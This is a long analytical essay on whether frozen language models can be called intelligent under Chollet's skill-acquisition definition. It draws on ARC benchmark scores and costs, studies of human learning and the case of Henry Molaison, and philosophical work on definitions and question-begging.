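| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million, plus embeddings | ARC and similar puzzles | About $670 in all | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | – | About 1,000 puzzles and altered copies | $0.67 in all | 44% | 7% |
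| AlexNot | None | Nothing, but has hand-written pattern-matchers | $0.000035 per puzzle | – | 13% |
| From-scratch entry, 2026 | 76 million | – | – | – | 36% |
| NVIDIA's 2025 winner | 4 billion | Pretraining and practice puzzles | $0.20 per puzzle | – | 24% |
| Frieder's entry, 2026 | 176 billion, compressed | Pretraining and later training | 12 hours on four cards | – | 87% |

TRM's cost is inferred from *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, which says an earlier $2 version of Vakde's model was 333 times cheaper than TRM. The scores come from a mix of public and hidden puzzles, so small differences between them mean little.

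CompressARC, TRM and Vakde's transformer all change their weights on the test puzzles' worked examples, so they are not frozen. This training seems to matter a lot for small networks. *arc tiny transformer models* lists a transformer with 50 million weights at 9% on ARC-AGI-1, and at 47.75% when it trains during the test and chooses among 128 candidate answers. Large frozen models score much higher without such training, but they start with far more information. These results are consistent with the view that a system can use this extra information to make up for not changing its weights.

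### Charging for prior information

A ranking by score puts Frieder's entry far above CompressARC. Two imaginary systems with results broadly similar to theirs can illustrate what would happen if the ranking also penalized prior information. The small system solves 20% of the puzzles and the large one solves 90%. Each solved puzzle gets the highest score the formula allows, and each unsolved puzzle gets zero.

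The small system starts each solved puzzle with a fifth of the solution and gets the rest from the examples, so P is 0.2 and E is 0.8. It scores at most 0.8 per solved puzzle and 0.16 on average. If the large system starts with nine tenths of each solution, it scores at most 0.1 per solved puzzle and 0.09 on average. The small system then scores higher, although it solves fewer than a quarter as many puzzles.

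But if the large system's priors are only 0.8, its average rises to 0.18 and it ranks higher again. The order changes when its priors are about 0.82, and no one can measure priors anywhere near that precisely. So a critic can reasonably say that a frontier model's ARC score overstates its intelligence in Chollet's sense, but cannot use the formula to show that CompressARC is more intelligent.

The number of weights is a poor substitute for the missing measurement. It limits how much a network can have learned, but P depends on how much of that is relevant to the puzzle. A small model trained only on ARC could contain most of what a short solution requires, while a large model could contain a lot of information about other subjects and little about grids. Training from scratch doesn't guarantee limited preparation either. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a model with 150 million weights that scored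 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on a collection that included large sets of puzzles made for the purpose.

### Data, moves, computing and money

People often call one of these systems more efficient than another without saying what it uses less of. The formula measures how efficiently a system uses information, while the leaderboards mostly report other quantities.

| Kind of efficiency | What it counts | In the 2019 formula? | On ARC leaderboards? |
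|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Relevant information, from the start and from training | Yes | No, though each puzzle has a fixed set of examples |
| Actions | Moves in a game | Only through the new information they bring | Yes, in the ARC-AGI-3 score |
| Computing power | Calculations in training or use | No | Only indirectly, through cost |
| Money | The price of running the test | No | Yes, beside the score |

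Efficiency in moves can differ from efficiency in information. If a player walks into the same wall ten times, all ten moves lower the player's ARC-AGI-3 score, but only the first adds to experience in Chollet's formula, because the other nine teach the player nothing new. A single move that reveals half the rules adds a great deal of experience but counts as only one action.

Two systems can also get the same score with different numbers of moves. *Tycho* (2026) describes a harness that, with Claude Opus 5, scored 100 on the public games in 6,641 moves at a cost of $2,990. GPT-6.2 Astra with the provider adapter also scored 100, in 6,147 moves. Because 100 is the maximum score, the results don't reflect the 8% more moves that the first system used.

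ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task and describes the relationship as a key measure of efficiency. This helps buyers and exposes systems that get their scores by trying huge numbers of possibilities. But as Vakde points out, the cost covers only computing during the test, so it leaves out a language model's pretraining, which may have cost many millions of dollars. Vakde's 67 cents includes all the training, so plotting it beside a language model's cost per task compares a figure that includes training with one that mostly leaves it out. Vakde now compares the model only with other systems that train during the test.

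Prices also change for reasons unrelated to learning. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. At its low setting, Luna had scored 34.2% on ARC-AGI-1 for four cents a puzzle. *BDH-CQ* was about 57 times cheaper to run than Luna before the cut and about 11 times cheaper after it. Neither model had changed, so the amount of information each needed to solve a puzzle stayed the same.

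## What human psychology says about learning and intelligence

*On the universal definition of intelligence* argues that "intelligence" should mean the same thing for machines as it does for people, because otherwise one word stands for two different concepts. If intelligence is the efficient acquisition of skills, intelligent people should learn faster than others, and a person who can no longer form lasting memories should lose much of their intelligence. The psychological evidence doesn't clearly support either prediction.

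### The capacity to learn

In 1921 the Journal of Educational Psychology asked leading psychologists what they thought intelligence was, and published their replies as a symposium called *Intelligence and Its Measurement*. Several of them treated learning as central. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists Dearborn's answer, "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", and Herbert Woodrow's, "the capacity to acquire capacity". Woodrow's is very close to Chollet's definition, though it does not mention efficiency.

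Colvin, who also equated intelligence with the capacity to learn, pointed out that the tests of the time could reveal how well people learn only if they had had the same opportunities. The tests asked about vocabulary, general information and arithmetic, all of which people had already learned. If two children have had the same schooling and one knows more, that child is presumably the better learner. Chollet's requirement that test-takers start with similar knowledge follows the same reasoning.

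Colvin wrote that a person is intelligent in so far as he "has learned, or can learn" to adjust to his environment. Either is enough, so a frozen model that learned a great deal in training could qualify even if it never learns anything again. Rudolf Pintner defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to relatively new situations and traced it to how easily the nervous system can be modified, which supports those who doubt that frozen models can be intelligent.

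Other contributors did not define intelligence by learning. Thorndike defined intellect by performance, as the ability to respond well by the standard of truth or fact. Lewis Terman chose abstract thinking, and Thurstone emphasised the capacity to hold back an instinctive reaction and reconsider it. Even so, Sternberg and Kaufman report that the contributors as a group stressed the ability to learn and adapt. A much later statement signed by 52 experts, also in Legg and Hutter's collection, lists learning quickly and learning from experience alongside reasoning, planning and solving problems. Psychologists have therefore supported the weaker form of step 1, that intelligence involves learning, more than the claim that it consists of learning.

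### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

In the 1940s the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into fluid intelligence, which is the ability to reason about new problems, and crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill. Vocabulary tests mainly measure crystallized intelligence. A common test of fluid intelligence is Raven's Progressive Matrices, which shows a three-by-three grid of patterns with the last one missing. The test-taker has to work out the rule and pick the missing pattern from eight choices.

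Cattell thought that people use their fluid intelligence to learn, and that the knowledge and skills they gain make up their crystallized intelligence. Someone who reasons quickly but has never been to school would have a lot of fluid intelligence and little crystallized intelligence. The reverse would be true of a language model that was trained on most of the internet but cannot solve a new kind of puzzle. Chollet saw the models of 2019 in roughly this way.

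Chollet says that his definition encompasses fluid intelligence, and an ARC puzzle resembles a Raven item without the multiple choice. But a Raven test takes less than an hour and gives no feedback after the practice items. It measures how well people work out a rule on the spot, not how much they improve over weeks of practice or whether they remember what they learned the next day. All three are learning in the ordinary sense, and someone could be good at one and poor at the others.

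### Gains from practice

In *The Relation Between Abilities and Improvement with Practice* (1938), Woodrow tested whether learning and intelligence go together. Fifty-six people practised seven tasks for 39 days and took several intelligence tests. The tasks included adding rows of numbers, solving anagrams, crossing out letters according to complicated instructions, and drawing simple shapes at speed. The average adding score rose from 47 to 86, and the average anagram score from 34 to 51.

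How much a person improved had almost nothing to do with intelligence. Woodrow used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds what a set of scores have in common, to extract a factor resembling general intelligence. On six of the seven tasks, the gains had loadings on this factor (much like correlations) between −0.21 and 0.01. Because there were so few people, Woodrow treated loadings between −0.26 and 0.26 as probably due to chance. Only the gains in crossing out letters, with a loading of 0.35, showed a possible link.

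Woodrow also found no general ability to improve. People who gained a lot on one task did not tend to gain a lot on all the others. This is a problem for treating human learning efficiency as a single trait, though Woodrow himself had defined intelligence as the capacity to acquire capacity. He returned to the subject in 1946, and for decades psychologists cited his work as a reason to treat learning and intelligence as separate.

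Woodrow was more cautious about his conclusions than many who cited him. He warned that going from 90 to 95 correct answers may take a much greater increase in ability than going from 40 to 45. Raw gains would then understate the progress of people who started high, and he had little doubt that a better scale would change his conclusions considerably. The tasks are also a weakness, because drawing shapes quickly requires little understanding and gives strong reasoners few chances to benefit from reasoning.

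### Harder things to learn

Later researchers found a clear link by making the learning harder. Williams and Pearlberg (2006), in *Learning of three-term contingencies correlates with Raven scores*, gave college students lists in which each word led to three others, depending on which key the student pressed. Students' learning speed correlated with their Raven scores at about 0.5, which means that about a quarter (0.5 squared) of the variation in one measure goes with variation in the other.

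In *Associative learning predicts intelligence above and beyond working memory and processing speed* (2009), Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues gave the same task to 169 students aged 16 to 18 at a selective college in Cambridge. A student might see the word LAB, then press A to get PUN, B to get TRY and C to get EGG. There were ten such words, so the students had 30 links to learn. They recalled about three on average after one round of study and about 19 after four.

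The researchers combined this task with an easier one that used simple word pairs, and estimated general intelligence from Raven's test, a verbal test and a test of mentally rotating shapes. After they corrected for measurement error, learning correlated with intelligence at 0.45, nearly as high as the 0.48 for working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. Learning still predicted intelligence when they controlled for working memory and mental speed. Together, the three accounted for 40% of the variation in intelligence.

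Kaufman and colleagues think earlier studies missed the link between learning and intelligence because their learning tasks were too easy. Their own results only partly support this, because the harder task correlated only slightly more strongly with intelligence than the easier one did (about 0.33 versus 0.29 in the later rounds).

The task controls well for priors, because nobody knows beforehand that LAB and A lead to PUN, and everyone gets the same number of rounds. But it requires no generalization. The links are arbitrary and the final test covers exactly the ones the students studied, so by Chollet's formula its generalization difficulty is zero and learning it doesn't count toward intelligence. The task measures how quickly people memorize, but it may not measure that cleanly, because recalling PUN means suppressing TRY and EGG. In *Predicting performance on the Raven's Matrices*,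 Lilienthal, Tamez and colleagues investigated whether efficient retrieval despite such interference explains the task's link with reasoning.

The studies also leave open which ability helps the other. A good reasoner might learn the list faster by inventing a rule or a story to connect the words. Xuezhu Ren and colleagues followed 160 Chinese schoolchildren from fourth to sixth grade to find out. Petrova (2026) reports in *Longitudinal study links associative learning gains to later improvements in fluid intelligence* that children who did better than their own usual level at learning associations one year tended to make larger gains in reasoning the next, and that the same held in the other direction. The sample was small, and because the study only observed the children, it cannot establish cause. If the result is right, part of a person's reasoning ability comes from things they learned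 a year or more earlier and kept.

### Different starts, similar rates

Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result in 2023 in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*. They analysed 1.3 million observations from 27 datasets from online courses in mathematics, science and languages, from elementary school to college. Young (2024) puts the number of students at over 6,000. Before practising, students in the lower half answered about 55% of questions correctly and those in the upper half about 75%. But students improved at very similar rates, typically by about 0.1 in log odds each time they practised a given skill.

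Log odds are a way of measuring accuracy that allows for how hard it is to improve a score that is already high, which was Woodrow's worry. Someone with a probability p of answering correctly has log odds of

ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds of a correct answer are 0.20 at 55% accuracy, 1.10 at 75%, and 1.39 at 80%. If each practice question raises the log-odds by 0.1, a student who starts at 75% needs about three questions to reach 80%, while one who starts at 55% needs about twelve. Both students improve at the same rate, and the first reaches 80% sooner only because they knew more at the start, though a teacher would probably call them the faster learner.

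In *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali found the same pattern among more than 15,000 students, though all three work for Carnegie Learning, which sells teaching software. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* also found it in a chemistry course, where the middle half of students started between 54% and 69% and then had nearly parallel learning curves.

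Skycak's *Critique of Paper* gives good reasons to doubt that the rates are as similar as this suggests. Skycak calculates from the published figures that a student at the 75th percentile learns 1.5 to 2 times as fast as one at the 25th, a large difference over several years of school. Skycak also objects that the analysis ignores whatever students learn from the lesson before the practice questions. If one student understands most of a topic from the explanation and another understands none of it, the analysis credits the first with more initial knowledge, when that student actually learned faster.

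The estimated variation in learning rate also depends on which answers the analysis includes. Refitting the same statistical model to the same 27 datasets, with different amounts of each student's practice, raised this estimate by a median of 118% in one version and made it several times larger in another. The estimated variation in starting knowledge stayed about the same.

Learning rates per question can also differ from learning rates per hour. *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* followed 36 people through ten sessions of an online Python course. The fastest went through the lessons two and a half times as quickly as the slowest, and the faster learners also wrote more accurate programs at the end. These learners set their own pace through explanations as well as exercises, so their speed here includes differences that Koedinger's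 method would count as starting knowledge.

Koedinger's study does not directly contradict Williams and Pearlberg, because it compared students' learning rates with one another, not with their intelligence scores. It also covers well-designed courses with immediate feedback, which may give students some of what a strong reasoner would otherwise work out alone. Together, the evidence suggests that intelligent people learn complicated material somewhat faster, that the relationship is moderate, and that much of what looks like quick learning comes from knowing more at the start.

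A defender of Chollet's definition can accept this, because the definition may capture what separates people from other learners even if it explains little about what separates one person from another. Human learning rates in these studies differ by a factor of two or three, while AlphaStar needed thousands of times as much practice as a professional player. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) applies the definition to animals in this way. Chimpanzees can acquire sign language but do so much more slowly than humans, which the paper takes to suggest that they are less intelligent, at least in that domain. But the definition also accounts for what a learner starts with, and humans may be born with more of what language requires, so the chimpanzees may be slower because they have more to learn rather than because they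 learn less efficiently.

### Henry Molaison

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy, and removed the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. His seizures became less frequent, but he could no longer form lasting memories of events. Researchers called him H.M. until his death in 2008 to protect his privacy.

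The psychologist Brenda Milner examined him in 1955. He gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27. He scored 67 on a standard memory test, where 100 is average, yet his IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation. The small rise may reflect fewer seizures or ordinary variation between tests, but his IQ clearly had not collapsed.

He could keep something in mind as long as he concentrated on it. Milner once asked him to remember the number 584, and he remembered it for 15 minutes by working out sums that connected the digits. About a minute after she changed the subject, he had forgotten both the number and the task. He could repeat six digits straight after hearing them, but he could not repeat a string of seven even after 25 repetitions. Most people can learn a string that long in a few attempts.

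He could still learn some things. Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, which is awkward at first because movements appear reversed. He improved over three days and kept his progress overnight, even though each day he didn't remember having tried it before. This kind of learning may have little to do with intelligence in anyone. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* reports four experiments on learning sequences of movements without awareness, in which everyone learned but nobody was consistently better at it than anyone else. The same people differed reliably in working memory and mental speed.

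Molaison also learned a few facts after his operation, so he had lost most but not all of his retention. Years later he could draw the floor plan of a house he had moved into since the operation, and he recognised some names that had become famous after 1953.

His case shows that a person can reason normally, and get a normal IQ score, after losing most of the ability to keep new knowledge. Researchers who worked with him for decades described him as a man of above-average intelligence with a terrible memory, and they saw no contradiction in that. Their description makes sense only if "intelligent" in its ordinary sense doesn't require lasting memory of new events.

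Molaison's case does not show that intelligence could have developed without retention, because he had 27 years of learning before the operation, including language, schooling and habits of thought. His IQ score also does not show that he still learned well, since the test took a single sitting and relied partly on vocabulary and general information from before the operation. As Colvin saw, inferring someone's capacity to learn from what they have learned assumes a normal history. That assumption fails for Molaison, who had largely lost the capacity but kept the knowledge.

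A frozen model resembles him in some respects. *A Definition of AGI* applies the word "amnesia" to models without long-term storage. The table compares him with a model that has no notes or other saved records.

| | Molaison after the operation | Frozen model without notes |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier learning | 27 years, with gaps in his memory of the last few | Training |
| Solving a problem in one sitting | Normal, with an IQ of 112 | Ranges from very poor to excellent, depending on the model |
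| What it can hold in the meantime | About six digits, and only with attention | The text of whole books, though less reliably as the context fills |
| Memory of new events | Nearly all gone within minutes of a distraction | Intact while it stays in the context, and gone in the next session |
| New skills that last | Some motor skills | None |
| Lasting physical change from use | Yes, because his brain still changed with practice | No, because the weights stay the same |

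Within a session, the model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game over hundreds of moves. Molaison could not have done this if it required remembering the early moves after his attention had shifted. But his mirror drawing improved a little each day, while the model starts each new session unchanged by the previous ones.

By Chollet's definition, Molaison's intelligence over the full range of human tasks would have fallen steeply after his 1953 operation, although his IQ held steady. Forgetting one task before starting the next would not have lowered his score, since the formalism treats each task as a fresh start. But many human tasks take hours or weeks to learn, and he would have forgotten most of what he needed before reaching the required level of skill. Anyone who thinks he remained as intelligent as before therefore has a reason to doubt that the definition captures what people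 ordinarily mean by intelligence. The alternative is to keep the definition and accept that the operation reduced his intelligence in a way that IQ tests did not detect at all.

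## Whether the definition begs the question against frozen models

If Chollet's definition gives a doubtful result for Henry Molaison, it may do the same for frozen models. Some defenders of those models go further and say that critics chose a definition that rules the models out from the start. That complaint is fair against some versions of the critics' argument, but it mostly doesn't apply to Chollet's definition, which lacks the condition that would exclude frozen models.

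### What begging the question is

An argument begs the question when one of its premises assumes the conclusion, so that anyone who doubts the conclusion has no reason to accept the premise. For example, someone might defend a diarist's honesty by pointing to the first page of the diary, where the diarist promises that every word is true. That promise is evidence only if the diarist is honest, which is the point in doubt.

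The conclusion of every valid argument follows from its premises, and an argument can start from a definition without begging the question. For example, suppose mammals are defined as the animals that feed their young on milk. Whales feed their young on milk, so they are mammals. A sailor who thought whales were fish could accept this definition because it groups dogs, bats and horses sensibly. If he then saw a whale nursing its calf, he would have to change his mind. Now suppose the definition were "land animals that feed their young on milk". The argument that whales are not mammals would be just as valid, but an opponent could ask why the definition includes "land". If the only reason is to exclude whales, the argument begs the question.

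The argument against frozen models concludes that a frozen model is not generally intelligent. If we replace "generally intelligent" with the definition in step 1, the conclusion becomes that a frozen model does not efficiently acquire new skills, which is a slightly weaker version of step 2. This is where the argument is open to the charge of begging the question. So everything that observation could confirm or refute is in step 2. Step 1 only allows us to describe the finding with the word "intelligent", and how much that matters depends on what kind of definition step 1 is.

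### Reporting, stipulating and sharpening

Some definitions, like those in a dictionary, report how people use a word, and they can be wrong. If step 1 is this kind of definition, it is incomplete at best. The researchers who worked with Molaison continued to call him intelligent, and Chollet recalls a 1986 exercise in which two dozen prominent psychologists all defined intelligence somewhat differently.

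Other definitions are stipulations about how a word will be used. A contract may define "the Property" as a certain house, and that definition can't be false, but it binds only the people who sign. A critic who merely stipulates that "intelligence" means efficient skill acquisition can conclude that frozen models lack it, but that conclusion doesn't contradict anyone who uses the word in another sense.

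A definition can also replace a vague everyday concept with a sharper one that serves the same purpose better. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication. *A General Theory of Intelligence Topics* quotes his 1950 description of it as the "transformation of an inexact, prescientific concept" into an exact one. One of Carnap's examples was "fish", which once covered whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept because they could state many more general truths about the animals it covered.

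Carnap set four tests for the new concept. It should be similar enough to the old one to take its place in most cases. The rules for using it should be exact. It should be fruitful, meaning that it helps people state general laws. And it should be as simple as the other three tests allow. An explication is neither true nor false, but it can be better or worse, and evidence can help us judge which.

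Wang's tests for definitions of intelligence are nearly the same as Carnap's, except that Wang asks for a sharp boundary instead of exactness. Joseph Chen (2026) applies Carnap's four tests to six ways of defining intelligence, including IQ testing, reward and learning efficiency. He argues that existing definitions are too centred on humans to support comparisons with machines. Chollet thinks a human frame of reference is necessary, so he and Chen disagree about the purpose of a sharper concept of intelligence.

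In 1938 another philosopher, Charles Stevenson, described a less innocent use of definitions. Many words carry praise as well as a meaning. A persuasive definition gives such a word a new meaning while keeping the praise, and so redirects people's admiration without giving them a reason. In his example, people admire "culture", meaning wide reading and familiarity with the arts. When a speaker announces that true culture is imaginative sensitivity, the listeners begin to admire that instead. Stevenson noticed that persuasive definitions often include the words "true" or "real".

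"Intelligent" is a word of praise, and ARC Prize's leaderboard page uses the adjective "true", a telltale sign of a persuasive definition: "True intelligence isn't just about solving problems, but solving them efficiently". A persuasive definition may still be a good one, but the word "true" is not an argument for it.

### How well Chollet's definition does as an explication

Chollet comes close to calling his definition an explication, though he does not use the word. He writes that it is not the "one true" definition and that he does not expect broad agreement on it. He wants it to change how researchers think about broad abilities and to give new tests a foundation. He also cites the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful.

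A definition offered on these terms can fail by being useless, and it cannot prove on its own that a system lacks intelligence. If several definitions are legitimate, a system may do badly on one and well on another, so a critic can conclude at most that frozen models lack intelligence in Chollet's sense.

He does not always keep to these terms. He asserts without qualification that the engineer who solves an IQ question displays intelligence and the resulting program does not. He is more careful when he claims that skill at no single task demonstrates intelligence, because he begins with "If intelligence lies in the process of acquiring skills". A critic who quotes that claim without the "if" presents a recommended definition as a discovery about intelligence.

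The definition does moderately well on similarity. Gurevich doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. When he asked Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner who has proposed his own model, educability, Valiant replied that the everyday concept is too broad for any model to match, so a model's author should say which real phenomenon it captures. Valiant asked which one Chollet's captures. A reasonable answer is the difference, which exists whatever we call it, between someone who can take on unfamiliar work after a little instruction and a program that has to be rebuilt for it.

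Chollet also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on ordinary usage. He notes that markets and biological evolution fit many accepted definitions of intelligence, yet people refuse to call them intelligent simply because they are not human-like enough. If he is right, a mismatch with ordinary usage is a less serious fault in a definition, and a critic's feeling that a frozen model can't really be intelligent is also weaker evidence.

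Exactness is harder to judge. The formula is precisely stated, but nobody can calculate it, and Gurevich showed that its ratios can depend heavily on the choice of programming language. The formula also fails Wang's version of the test because it makes intelligence a matter of degree with no boundary. Wang's standard seems too strict, since temperature is one of the most successful explications and has no sharp boundary between hot and cold either.

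The best argument for Chollet's definition is that a test built on it detected a large difference between two models that a test of more familiar skills missed. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models on knowledge, coding and reading, gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points, the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol. On ARC-AGI-3, the test built on Chollet's definition, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol with the same standard harness. The comparison is not clean, however. The research group Epoch AI combined more than 50 benchmarks and ranked Astra first among 267 models, so some conventional tests evidently registered a gain. Also, nobody outside OpenAI knows how much either model had practised on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3.

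The definition has also attracted plenty of work. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams entered the 2026 ARC competitions and that researchers submitted 708 papers, up from 90 in 2024, though nearly $1 million in prizes must explain some of this interest. The definition has been much less fruitful in Carnap's sense, that of yielding theorems or general laws. Gurevich notes that Chollet proves no theorems, and psychologists of learning have not found a general law that the definition would explain.

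### The premise that the argument leaves out

For the definition to beg the question, something in it would have to rule out frozen models before anyone tested one. Chollet's formalism requires a learner to improve within a task, starts it blank on the next one, and does not specify where it stores what it picks up. To reach the critics' verdict from there, the argument needs another premise, which is the third line here:

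1. General intelligence is the efficient acquisition of new skills.
2. A frozen model's weights do not change while it is in use.
3. A system acquires a new skill only if its weights change.
4. So a frozen model is not generally intelligent.

Line 2 is true by definition. If line 3 is read as a claim about the world, it implies that no system with fixed weights will get better at an unfamiliar task by working on it. Networks with fixed weights had already falsified that for simple tasks by 2016. Frieder's agents, which kept everything they learned about each ARC game in their context and files, make it very implausible for harder tasks.

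A critic can rescue line 3 by defining "acquire" to require a change in weights. Anything a system picks up without such a change is then not an acquired skill, however well the system plays afterwards. No experiment can then count against the premise, and the argument begs the question, because only someone who already thought that frozen models cannot learn would accept the premise. One can ask a critic what a frozen model would have to do to change their mind, to find out whether they treat line 3 as a definition or as a claim that evidence could refute.

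A critic could instead add the more modest premise that a skill counts as acquired only if the system still has it when the next task begins. People could accept this for reasons unrelated to language models. For example, we would hesitate to say that a pupil had learned French if they forgot it every night. So this premise does not beg the question, but it isn't Chollet's, and it fits awkwardly with his formula.

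Suppose two learners play two games in a row. Both were built with 0.2 of each solution, and another 0.3 of the second game's solution is something they can learn in the first. One learner forgets the first game. It starts the second with priors of 0.2 and has to get the remaining 0.8 from play, so by the limit derived earlier it can score at most

(1 − 0.2) / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.8

The other learner remembers. It starts the second game with priors of 0.5, needs only 0.5 from play, and can score at most

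(1 − 0.5) / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

If we let the learner's state carry over but keep the rest of the formula, retention counts as preparation and lowers the ceiling. An extension to lifelong learning would need a different formula, perhaps one that adds up experience over both games. The forgetful learner would then need 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and the one that remembers 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, so retention would count in a learner's favor. Chollet did not work out such an extension, and a critic who relies on retention has to supply one.

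The wording of Chollet's paper gives critics of the definition little more support. He describes developer-aware generalization as an ability of a system "either learning or static", and his example is a classifier with hard-coded rules. A fixed program can therefore generalize in his sense, though he would not call it intelligent for that alone. He writes that his definition encompasses memory, but he does not say that the memory must outlast the task.

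His reaction to Astra also suggests that he did not think his definition excluded frozen models. According to Pixel Magazine, he said that progress had been twice as fast as he predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for AGI. A frozen model's score would have given him little reason to do so if he had thought such models were excluded.

### Definitions with the answer built in

Other definitions do rule out frozen models in advance. The clearest example equates general intelligence with learning that leaves a lasting change inside the system. The essay that calls continual learning the missing piece of AGI comes close to this definition, since it does not count saved notes as learning.

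Hendrycks and his co-authors take a milder approach. They give long-term memory storage ten of their hundred points, so a frozen model without notes cannot get full marks. They can defend this requirement by pointing out that it comes from a theory psychologists built from tests on people, long before anyone argued about frozen language models. The good definition of mammals had the same kind of independent support. Someone who had never heard of language models could agree that a list of human cognitive abilities should include memory, so including it does not beg the question.

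Chollet argues that AI researchers should not treat the psychologists' list as a strict template, because psychologists still dispute it and it may be too closely tied to humans. The answer is also limited because the theory behind the list is based on which abilities vary together among people, whose brains all change with use. We can't tell from it which of those abilities a machine would need.

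The theory also does not justify refusing credit for notes. Hendrycks and his co-authors made that further decision themselves. It has some merit, since an examiner who tests a person's memory does not allow a notebook. But that examiner is measuring one component, and when we want to know what a person can do in general, we normally let them write things down. Chollet grants in a footnote that outside resources make human intelligence more general, though he considers the gain incremental.

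### The same charge against skill-based definitions

Critics of frozen models can reply that defining intelligence as skill also begs the question. Under that definition, a model can have any level of intelligence even if it has learned nothing since training, so the definition rules out the critics' worry without answering it.

Chollet contrasts two definitions of AI. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1968 of machines performing "tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans". Multiplying two long numbers takes some intelligence when a person does it, so a pocket calculator partly meets this definition. The other definition, which the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo paraphrased from John McCarthy, requires machines to do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". A model that had practised everything in advance could fully meet Minsky's definition without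 meeting McCarthy's at all.

Still, a definition based on skill does not guarantee that frozen models count as intelligent. They have to do the tasks, and in 2023 they could not do most of them. People also accepted such definitions decades before language models existed, for unrelated reasons. But the choice of tasks can beg the question. If an evaluator includes only tasks that fit into one session, a model's lack of retention can never lower its score. This is no fairer than counting only changes in weights, which would prevent anything a model does in a session from raising its score.

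The prestige of the word tempts people on this side too, because a company benefits from a definition that its product meets. Pixel Magazine reports that Astra is the first model for which OpenAI itself has spoken of an "AGI era", and in his first comments Marcus challenged the company's co-founder Greg Brockman over claims that it was AGI.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* offers an alternative to choosing between the two camps. It treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of settings, and argues that any reduction of this ability to a single quantity is arbitrary. An AI may be superhuman in one domain and worse than people in another, and may combine real insight with errors that few humans would make. On this account, a model that masters an unfamiliar game and forgets it by the next session is strange, but the forgetting does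 not settle whether the model is intelligent.

This account describes present models better than a flat yes or no. But anyone who expects odd failures can excuse each one, so its defenders should say beforehand which failures would count against a system.

### ARC-AGI-4 and the moving target

People who suspect that frozen models can never win may point to the history of the ARC tests. In March 2026 The Decoder described the first two versions as effectively saturated and the third as aimed at the next open gap. By November a model had scored 100% on the third. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize Foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027. The new version is about what the organisers call the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation.

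ARC Prize says its series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, which would justify new versions as AI advances. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. New versions are fair as long as they change only the test and not this definition, just as a thermometer with a wider range still measures temperature. ARC Prize has also made the target easier for machines to reach, by replacing the second-best player's count with the median as the standard for human efficiency.

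Invention is harder to defend on these grounds than the earlier steps. In the first three versions, the designers already know the rule or the goal, and ordinary people can find it. Having an idea that nobody has had before may be a different ability from picking up a skill quickly, and most people seldom do it. Gurevich mentions doubts about whether Chollet's definition captures creativity. If those doubts are sound, ARC-AGI-4 will test something the definition left out, and the standard will have changed. ARC Prize could reply that humans learn to invent, so "any skill a human can" already covers it. That reply would be convincing if ordinary people can do the new tasks.

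According to Faisal, the organisers see two mathematical results from 2026, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, as showing that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has formalised them. They think this draws on the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests: finding goals, planning, memory and exploration. That may be right, but the Riemann hypothesis had been formally stated since 1859, and that had not been enough for anyone else to prove it. If people can always redescribe a new idea as a thorough search among old ones, the invention gap will never close, and "not yet AGI" will be true by definition. Fixing in advance what result would count guards against this risk, as ARC-AGI-3 did with its hidden games and human baseline.

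The series would end if its designers could no longer find a task that is easy for people but not for machines, so the project has not assumed its conclusion.

What the ARC-AGI tests score is also mild evidence against the charge that the definition begs the question. Players of ARC-AGI-3 must carry lessons from one level to the next, but no version of the test so far has scored whether a system keeps what it learned in one game for use in another. If the organisers had wanted a definition that frozen models must fail, that would have been the obvious thing to test next.

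## What frozen models do not keep between tasks

Two people can agree about everything a frozen model does and still argue about whether it is intelligent. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal if it arises only because the parties disagree about what a word means. One of his examples comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The man "goes round" the squirrel if that means passing north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing its front, sides and back. The dispute over whether he goes round it ends once people notice the two meanings.

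### Dropping the word "intelligent"

Chalmers tests for verbal disputes by elimination:

1. The parties stop using the disputed word.
2. They look for a sentence without that word which they still disagree about, and whose truth would help settle the original dispute.
3. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the world, and they can argue about that sentence instead. If they find none, the dispute was probably only about the word.

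He allows an exception for words so basic that no other words can express the disagreement, which may include "good". "Intelligent" is probably not that basic, since people have defined it in many other terms.

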